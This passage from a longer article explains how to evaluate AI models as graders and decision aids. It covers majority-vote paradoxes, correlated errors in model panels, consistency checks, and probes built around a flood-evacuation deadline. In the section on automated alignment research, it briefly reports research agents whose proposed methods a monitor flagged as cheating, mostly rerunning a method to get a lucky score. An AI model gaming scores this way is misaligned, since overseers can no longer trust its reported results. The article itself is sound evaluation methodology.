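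Grandi proves that majority voting always gives consistent results if every rule that links the statements can be broken down into rules about at most two statements each. Any two majorities have at least one voter in common, and that voter is consistent, so the majority can't accept two statements that contradict each other. But three majorities need not have a voter in common. In the table, a majority of judges accepts each of the statements that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable, but no judge accepts all three.

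The same problem can arise in technical decisions. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) gives the example of a committee that will deploy a network protocol only if it is both secure and scalable. The problem can also affect panels of AI models that grade answers against a checklist. Suppose an answer must meet three criteria, as in the spreadsheet test where one missed criterion meant failure, and each of three graders finds a different criterion unmet. Every criterion then passes by two votes to one, so a program that takes the majority on each criterion will pass the answer, although all three graders would fail it. If the graders disagree about only one criterion, taking the majority on each criterion gives the same result as taking the majority of their overall verdicts.

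A panel can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. Both methods have drawbacks. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that a vote on the conclusion leaves the premises undecided. A safety team would learn that the panel had rejected a system but not what to fix. A vote on the premises requires a clear division between premises and conclusion, which many questions don't have. It can also lead the panel to approve something that most of its members would reject.

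The two methods also make different mistakes. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare them in a model where reviewers vote independently and each is equally likely to be right about either premise. For three reviewers who are right 80% of the time, their formulas give:

| Vote on | Approves when both conditions hold | Approves when one condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | 80.3% | 9.3% |
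| Conclusion | 70.5% | 6.9% |

Voting on the premises leads to more correct approvals than voting on the conclusion, but also more wrong ones. Alabert and Farré prove that it is the better method if wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad. In this example, voting on the conclusion becomes better once a wrong approval is more than four times as bad as a wrong rejection. Most people would probably say that clearing a dangerous AI system is more than four times as bad as rejecting a safe one, so a small safety panel has a good reason to vote on the conclusion and record its reasons separately.

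Adding reviewers doesn't always remove the conflict. If both conditions hold and each reviewer judges each one correctly 60% of the time, only 36% of reviewers will be right about both, so a large panel will almost certainly accept each condition but reject the conclusion. The conflict disappears in large panels only if reviewers judge each condition correctly more than about 71% of the time (√0.5).

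### How independent a panel of models is

Alabert and Farré assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, but AI models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The formula that Kaur uses for related test questions also works for votes. With an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors, it gives:

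effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly more often than the best single model (71.8%). Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Some of these shared errors may come from doubtful reference answers, since people often disagreed about the sentences. But on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes.

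A multiple-choice test on Colombian law gave similar results. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

Bowkis and colleagues give shared weights as one reason to expect correlated errors. This suggests using models from different developers, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)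 found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a change of family does so little. They measure false agreement, which is how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

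false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 4.2%. A more accurate second reviewer therefore helps more than one from a different model family.

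The two correlations come from the study's comparison of pairs within and across families of 15 open-weight models. The team trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity, rather than its written answers, whether the model treats a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another it was 8.4% and 8.9%, so the advantage of mixing families disappeared.

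This weakens one reason in the institute's argument but not its conclusion. If models with different weights make mostly the same mistakes, shared weights can't be the main cause, but the mistakes are still linked and changing the supplier won't fix that. Kohli also estimates that comparable panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. However, members of the public who label sentences may be more varied than researchers who learned the same methods. These studies also compared different models, whereas the institute's plan would use many copies of one. Copies may make even more similar mistakes. In the path-tracing test, two failed runs of a model often gave the same wrong answer.

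### Whether mistakes would come to light anyway

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself. For example, nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on such correction, because the decisive experiment would be to deploy the system.

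That seems too strong for much of the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a lot of alignment work is ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. Researchers can repeat an experiment, or test a prediction on a weaker model, without deploying anything dangerous. Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual research, which people have to judge mainly by thinking the question through. But he expects automated experiments to help here too, since agents could use them to test and improve the methods for judging other kinds of research.

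Anthropic published evidence for the hopeful view in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods, tried them and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks per fault. The researchers then tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

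The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

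Benchmarks with clear scores can therefore catch many bad ideas without relying on a reviewer's opinion. Someone still has to decide what the scores mean for a system in use. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

The study also gives a small example of how hard it is to combine results. A method failed the check for side effects only if a model's score on a general benchmark fell by clearly more than chance could explain. On an instruction-following test, scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed. But if the training had no effect on this skill, scores would rise about as often as they fell, and the probability of ten independent falls would be about 1 in 1,000.

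The ten comparisons are not independent, because they use the same 200 prompts and only five original models. Even if we count them as only five, the probability of getting this result by chance is about 3%. The training therefore probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions, although no single comparison shows it. Chen and colleagues note that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that a skill is unchanged.

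### Proposed remedies

One way to avoid counting the same assumption ten times is to include it in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain statements with arrows from each statement to those that depend on it and a probability for each link. Bowkis and colleagues point to these networks, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020 for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). In the example with ten experiments, each result would have one arrow from "the system is safe" and another from "the system behaves the same in tests as in use". A program would then calculate the 17%. This method accounts only for links that someone has thought of, and the program still needs the 20% as an input.

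Another proposal is to test whether agents can forecast sets of linked events. Suppose two neighbouring rivers each have a 10% chance of flooding on a given night. If the floods were independent, both would happen on 1% of nights. If the same storms usually cause both, the figure might be 8%. A model that gives 10% for each river and 1% for both would then have the right probability for each river but combine them as if the floods were independent. Over 500 nights, it would predict 5 double floods, when about 40 would occur. Evaluators can score such forecasts against what happened, which they can't do for a verdict on a future AI system. But skill at forecasting floods might not carry over to judging research papers.

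The paper also suggests reducing the amount of evidence. An agent would carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much the new studies had preserved. People could check a few studies more carefully than they could check thousands. But if the original papers all share a false assumption, new studies that capture their findings faithfully will probably share it.

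To find out which review methods work, researchers need hard judgements with known answers. They could use questions that are easy for specialists but hard for others, or research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff. They could also have one team hide errors in a set of papers and another try to find them with the help of agents.

Splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones is less promising than it sounds, because some of the smaller ones will still be matters of opinion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test how well models judge those. It contains 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Six people rated the critiques for qualities such as correctness, clarity and how much they weaken the argument, and one main rater rated almost all of them. The idea is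 that people who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree about whether a particular objection is any good.

One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong, because that premise is only about what she believes. Three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The better objection is that the moral claim comes in with the second premise, since her beliefs include one about what Bertie ought to do.

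GPT-5 was the best judge among the models tested. On 209 critiques that two of the experts had both rated, its scores differed from the main rater's by 0.208 on average, while the second expert's differed by 0.139. Extended reasoning made little difference, slightly reducing the ranking errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and increasing those of Claude Sonnet 4. Cooper and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, doesn't carry over to questions like these.

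These models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. But a higher score might not reflect better judgement, because the long critiques that the team wrote itself are almost always strong, and a model could do well by recognising their style. The experts also disagreed at first, often because they had read the same text differently. After seven or eight hours of meetings about 52 of the critiques, only three large disagreements remained.

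Each rating also covers only one critique. A model could rate ten critiques exactly as the experts do and still count them as ten separate reasons when all ten depend on the same premise.

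## Building a probe for a costly decision

A probe is a small test for one suspected kind of error. The flood office, for example, may worry that a model will overlook the flooded road. Public benchmarks probably don't test for this, so the office has to write its own questions.

Software engineers have long tested programs for particular faults in this way. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the practice to language models with CheckList. *M³-Test* (2026) describes CheckList as organising an evaluation around capabilities and types of test. Some CheckList tests are simple cases that any competent model should get right. Others change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a person's name, or one that should move the answer in a known direction. A probe for a costly decision can use all of these. It also needs separate questions about the sub-judgements, so the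 evaluator can tell where an error comes from.

### Writing the questions

The evaluator starts by writing down the sub-judgements and the rule that joins them. For the evacuation, the rule is:

latest start = (river time or road time, whichever is earlier) − length of the evacuation

The road floods at 16:00 and the evacuation takes five hours, so the latest start time is 11:00. If the road stays dry, only the river's 18:00 deadline applies, and the latest start time is 13:00.

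With the rule in this form, a program can calculate the reference answer for any new set of numbers. The evaluator can also work out which wrong answer each suspected error would produce. In the original example, the forecast gives 21:00 as the time of the highest water. A model that used this time and also ignored the road would answer 16:00. A model that read everything correctly but forgot to subtract the five hours would answer 16:00 too. Moving the highest water to 22:00 separates the two:

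| Error | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 11:00 |
| Ignores the road | 13:00 |
| Uses the time of the highest water | 15:00 |
| Forgets the length of the evacuation | 16:00 |
| Uses the highest water and ignores the road | 17:00 |

The next step is to write variants of each question. In one, the road stays dry, and the answer should differ from the original by a known amount. Others change the wording, the order of the facts or an irrelevant detail, such as the year the town built its bridge, and should leave the answer at 11:00.

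Even a small rewording can change what follows from a statement. If "the only road out" becomes "the main road out", people may have another way to leave, and 11:00 no longer follows. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which "my car has four wheels" implies that I own a car but "my vehicle has four wheels" does not. Its method avoids most of these unintended changes by altering the logical formula behind a statement and then having a language model translate the result into English.

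They used it to test six models on 3,091 pairs of logically equivalent questions. When only the arrangement of the premises changed, for example through reordering or repetition, the models contradicted themselves on 16% of pairs. The rate was 33% when abstract symbols replaced meaningful words, and 34% when the team restated the conclusion, for example by adding "or five times five equals one". An evaluator who only shuffles sentences may therefore miss contradictions that other kinds of rewording would reveal.

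### Covering combinations of conditions

An error may appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose the office lists six yes/no properties of its cases: whether the forecast is a table, whether the road floods, whether the message contains irrelevant detail, whether the forecast gives the time of the highest water, whether people have to start leaving on the previous day, and whether the times use the 12-hour clock. These properties allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and writing several questions for each would take a long time.

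Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. They use a covering array, a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two properties (or any three, or more) appears at least once. Six yes-or-no properties form 15 pairs with four combinations each, so a pairwise set has to cover 60 combinations. Each test covers 15 of them, so a few well-chosen tests are enough.

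Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, list the smallest possible sizes. For six yes/no properties, six tests cover every pair, twelve cover every triple and 21 cover every group of four. This set of six covers every pair:

| Test | Table | Road floods | Irrelevant detail | Highest water given | Start on previous day | 12-hour clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
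| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Lawrence and colleagues describe a simple construction. Every property is "no" in the first test. In the other five tests, each property is "yes" exactly three times, and no two properties have the same three tests. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so any two properties are both "yes" in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each property is also "yes" in at least one test where the other is "no". There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests are enough for up to ten properties. NIST (2008) provides tables of ready-made test sets for larger problems.

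But no test in this set combines a table, the time of the highest water and a start on the previous day. A model that misreads forecasts only when all three occur together would pass every test. Choosing any three of the six properties and a value for each gives 160 possible combinations. These six tests cover 110 of them, and a well-chosen set of twelve would cover them all.

Pairwise testing is popular because most software faults are simple. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, its studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors cause most software failures, progressively fewer involve three or more, and all or nearly all involve at most six. *TestifAI* (2026) says that using covering arrays to test AI assumes this pattern. The pattern may not hold for language models or for complicated rules. In the invented law on spacecraft crews, the exception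 for orbital missions matters only when four facts occur together, so a set of questions that covers every combination of three facts could still miss it. An evaluator who knows of such an exception should write a question for it.

High coverage also doesn't guarantee that tests will find errors. *M³-Test* notes that tests which activate more of a neural network's neurons can still be poor at finding its defects, so it judges test sets by the failures they expose.

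A covering array specifies which kinds of case to include but not how many of each. One run may be enough to reveal a fault in ordinary software, but a model may fail on only some cases of a given kind. The office could write ten different situations for each of the six rows and give each a twin in which only the road changes. That makes 120 questions, and each property is present in at least 30 situations. If the model fails on 10% of the cases with a certain property, 30 independent questions have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. The twins also extend coverage to every triple that includes the road.

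A more basic objection is that evaluators can only probe for errors they suspect. Covering arrays help a little because they include combinations nobody thought of, but someone still has to list the properties. If none of the six properties involves ice, the probe won't show whether the model mishandles ice jams. The office can add a random sample of its own past forecasts to the probe, and a new property whenever staff find an unexpected error, but staff will still discover some errors only when they use the model.

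### Agreeing on the answers first

As with the triage cases, experts should settle the reference answers before anyone runs a model. The experts here are a flood forecaster and an emergency planner, who may also find problems the evaluator missed. For example, the planner might object that nobody starts an evacuation with no time to spare. The question would then have to say whether the deadline should include a safety margin.

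Expert time is expensive, and checking all 120 questions at three minutes each would take each expert six hours. A program can calculate the answers, so the experts could check the rule carefully, read each situation once and look at a sample of the twins. The office can save more expert time by not testing for errors that would do little harm or that staff would notice immediately. It would still be unwise to skip the experts altogether. In the study that gave models help with mathematics problems in stages, two researchers examined 100 apparent failures and blamed 26 on faulty reference answers.

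The evaluator should also decide in advance how many times to ask each question, how to score the answers and what result would rule a model out. Someone who keeps adding questions until the model fails, or stops as soon as it has passed enough of them, can get almost any result.

### Running the probe and reading the results

The evaluator now asks the model about each sub-judgement alone, then asks the whole question, and then asks it again with the correct sub-answers supplied. Each prompt goes into a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. With three sub-judgements, each question needs five prompts, for a total of 600. Running every prompt three times, to separate recurring errors from occasional slips, raises the total to 1,800. This usually costs little compared with the experts' time.

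Some possible results for one pair of questions are:

| Sub-judgements alone | Whole question | With sub-answers supplied | Road stays dry | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 11:00 | 11:00 | 13:00 | No error on this pair |
| River time wrong | 15:00 | 11:00 | 17:00 | The model misreads the forecast |
| All correct | 13:00 | 11:00 | 13:00 | It overlooks the road unless someone points it out |
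| All correct | 13:00 | 13:00 | 13:00 | It has the facts but doesn't combine them correctly |
| All correct | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | It allows two extra hours whether or not the road floods |
| River time wrong | 11:00 | 11:00 | 13:00 | The separate question about the river may be unclear |

If the model answers 11:00 when given the sub-answers, staff may be able to prevent the error by having it list all the relevant times first. If it still answers 13:00 when given the right times, listing them is unlikely to help. Staff need to rerun the whole probe after any fix, because the fix may cause new errors, as the prompt about exemptions did on the spacecraft law.

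### Scoring by the cost of errors

Most benchmarks average all their questions equally. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point out that this treats every question as equally valuable. They derive better weights for a benchmark whose scores influence what AI developers work on. In the simplest case, with one question and one way to improve the model, the weight is:

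v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the social value of doing better on the question, x is how easily the developer can improve, s is the noise in the score and r is the developer's aversion to risk. A valuable question therefore gets less weight if progress on it is hard to make or measure. A flood office choosing between finished models can weight errors by the harm they cause and deal with noise by asking enough questions, because it isn't trying to influence developers.

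Suppose model A gets 98% of deadlines right, and all its mistakes are too late. Model B gets 90% right, and all its mistakes are too early. If one late deadline is as bad as L early ones, then over 100 cases model A's mistakes are as bad as 2L early deadlines, and model B's are as bad as 10. Model B is better if L is more than 5. The office only has to decide whether a late evacuation is more than five times as bad as an early one, so it doesn't need an exact value for L.

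The score should also reflect how often each kind of case occurs. Half of the probe's questions involve a flooded road, but perhaps only one in ten real cases does. If a model gets 20% of the flooded-road questions and 1% of the others wrong, its error rate is 10.5% on the probe but would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9% in the office's work.

This correction doesn't help if the evaluator chose individual questions because an earlier model had failed on them. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator then needs new questions chosen without regard to whether an earlier model failed on them.

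An average cost can hide a kind of case that the model handles very badly, so the evaluator should also report the worst slice. The evaluator should fix the slices in advance and treat the lowest score with some caution, because it may be low by chance. Each row of the covering array has 20 questions. If the questions were independent, a model with a true accuracy of 95% on every row would have about a 38% chance of scoring 85% or less on at least one of the six rows. Testing the worst row again with new questions will usually show whether the weakness is real.

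### When nobody knows the right answer

Some judgements behind a costly decision have no reference answer yet. If the office asks how likely the river is to top its bank before 2035, nobody can mark the reply today. An evaluator can still check whether the answers to related questions are consistent. The probability of a flood before 2035 can't be lower than the probability of one before 2030, and the probabilities of a flood and of no flood over the same period must add up to 100%.

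Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for models whose decisions people aren't skilled enough to judge. If a set of questions x₁, x₂, … has a certain relationship P, then the correct answers must have a relationship Q. A consistent model f satisfies:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

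They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). For 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. Even a beginner could see that at least one rating had to be badly wrong.

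Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such rare errors. The team found up to nine times as many of the most serious failures with a search that repeatedly modified positions to increase the inconsistency. The search found fewer of the smallest failures, so it suits an evaluator who mainly cares about large ones.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points on 10.9% of the questions. Its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in 58.8% of cases. The team also asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. For 78 of them, the model refused bail but granted it after the team made the criminal record worse, a sign of error that people can recognize without legal expertise.

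Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting work to ten checks. They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If the model gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, this is:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p and q add up to 100%. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the team's threshold for failing a check. For 1% and 89%, whose sum is also ten points from 100%, it is 0.057, because V gives more weight to errors in probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

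OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed more than half of the checks comparing its forecasts for an event and its opposite. Inconsistency was sometimes a good guide to accuracy. Across the models, inconsistency about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so a buyer who relied on that check alone could have been misled. The study covered only a few models, and some of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

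Making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Adjusting the forecasts to fit together better on one or two checks improved the model's results on those checks, but not reliably on the others. A model can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

Consistent answers can all be wrong. In the earlier example of two neighbouring rivers, a model gives each a 10% chance of flooding and a 1% chance that both flood. This passes the basic check, because the probability of both floods can be anything from 0% to 10%. The evaluator can then ask how likely the second river is to flood if the first one does. If the model answers 80%, the probability of both should be 10% × 80% = 8%, which contradicts its earlier answer of 1%. If it answers 10%, its answers are consistent but don't account for the storms that cause both floods.

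In the study of logically equivalent questions, the six models contradicted themselves on 21% to 29% of pairs and gave the same wrong answer twice on another 14% to 22%. These figures imply that when a model got the original question wrong, it repeated the mistake 50% to 71% of the time. A consistency check alone would have missed all of those errors. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) describes a public tool for running these checks. The tool needs no reference answers, which is its main advantage but also the reason it misses repeated mistakes.

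More consistent models may even be worse in some respects. Mancoridis and Hitzig (*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, 2026) asked ten models to produce something with a specified property and then judge whether their output had it. For example, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the new question. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a physician-confirmed set, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam scores.

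The evidence for this link is modest. It comes from ten models, and the link disappears when comparing concepts within a single model and weakens a lot without one of the 12 tests. A model that tends to approve whatever it sees would also look consistent. These limits are a good reason not to choose between two models by consistency alone. The flood office has reason to distrust a model whose forecasts contradict each other, but even when the forecasts agree, it needs to check them against past floods with known outcomes.

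### Testing the probe

If a model passes, it may be reliable, or the probe may be unable to detect the error. A positive control, a system with a known error, helps tell these apart. The office can write a short program that ignores the road and always subtracts five hours from the river time. It can also instruct a language model to treat the time the river peaks as the time it tops its bank. Both should get the same questions and grader as the real model, and if either passes, the probe is faulty.

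Detecting one planted error is weak evidence that the probe works. Even if it detects ten out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, by the same calculation as for ten correct answers. Planted errors also tend to be more regular than natural ones, so the probe will probably miss a larger share of natural errors.

The probe also needs cases that the model should pass. A program that applies the rule correctly should get full marks, and if it doesn't, a reference answer or the grader is wrong. The office can also give the model the same problem in a familiar setting. For example, if a ferry sails at 18:00, check-in closes at 16:00 and the drive to the port takes five hours, the latest time to leave home is 11:00. A model that gets this right but fails on the flood questions may have an error confined to that domain. If it fails on both, the cause is probably its reasoning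 or the format of the questions.

A program can easily grade a deadline, but the evaluator needs to test the program too, using replies such as "eleven in the morning", "11:00, or 13:00 if the road stays dry" and "10:30, to be safe". Answering 10:30 is earlier than necessary, but it is a much less dangerous mistake than 13:00, and the score should record the difference.

If a language model grades the replies, the choice of grader can affect the result more than any other factor. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements between graders about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projects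 that using three graders and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single grader and wording. A much larger design would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error only slightly further.

This shows how much the graders disagree but not which of them is right. To determine that, the evaluator needs human labels or responses whose correct grade is already known, as Messing notes. Consistency checks can also help, since rewording a reply without changing its deadline shouldn't change the grade. *SANE* (2026) automates such tests.

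Someone should also read the replies. Zhou, Li and colleagues sampled 360 of the 4,613 contradictions their method had reported and found only five false alarms, four from faulty translation and one from a misread answer. However, people checked only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged as doubtful, so they may have missed some false alarms. The flood office has few enough questions to read every failure. It should also read a random sample of the passes, because an overly generous grader will pass wrong answers.

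Even a well-tested probe can lose its value once developers train on its questions or similar ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained small models by reinforcement learning on either the training questions or the test questions of four benchmarks. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the larger model scored 91.1% with the training questions and 91.8% with the test questions, so practice on similar questions helped almost as much as practice on the test itself.

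That practice would help the office if it taught the model to read river forecasts, but the improvement may be narrow. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 29% to 46% on the most similar new problems but hardly changed on less similar ones. A model could likewise learn to answer published questions about rivers and still misjudge a tidal flood.

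The office can therefore publish its rule and a few sample questions while keeping the rest private. Whenever it retests a model after an update, it should add new situations that no developer could have seen.
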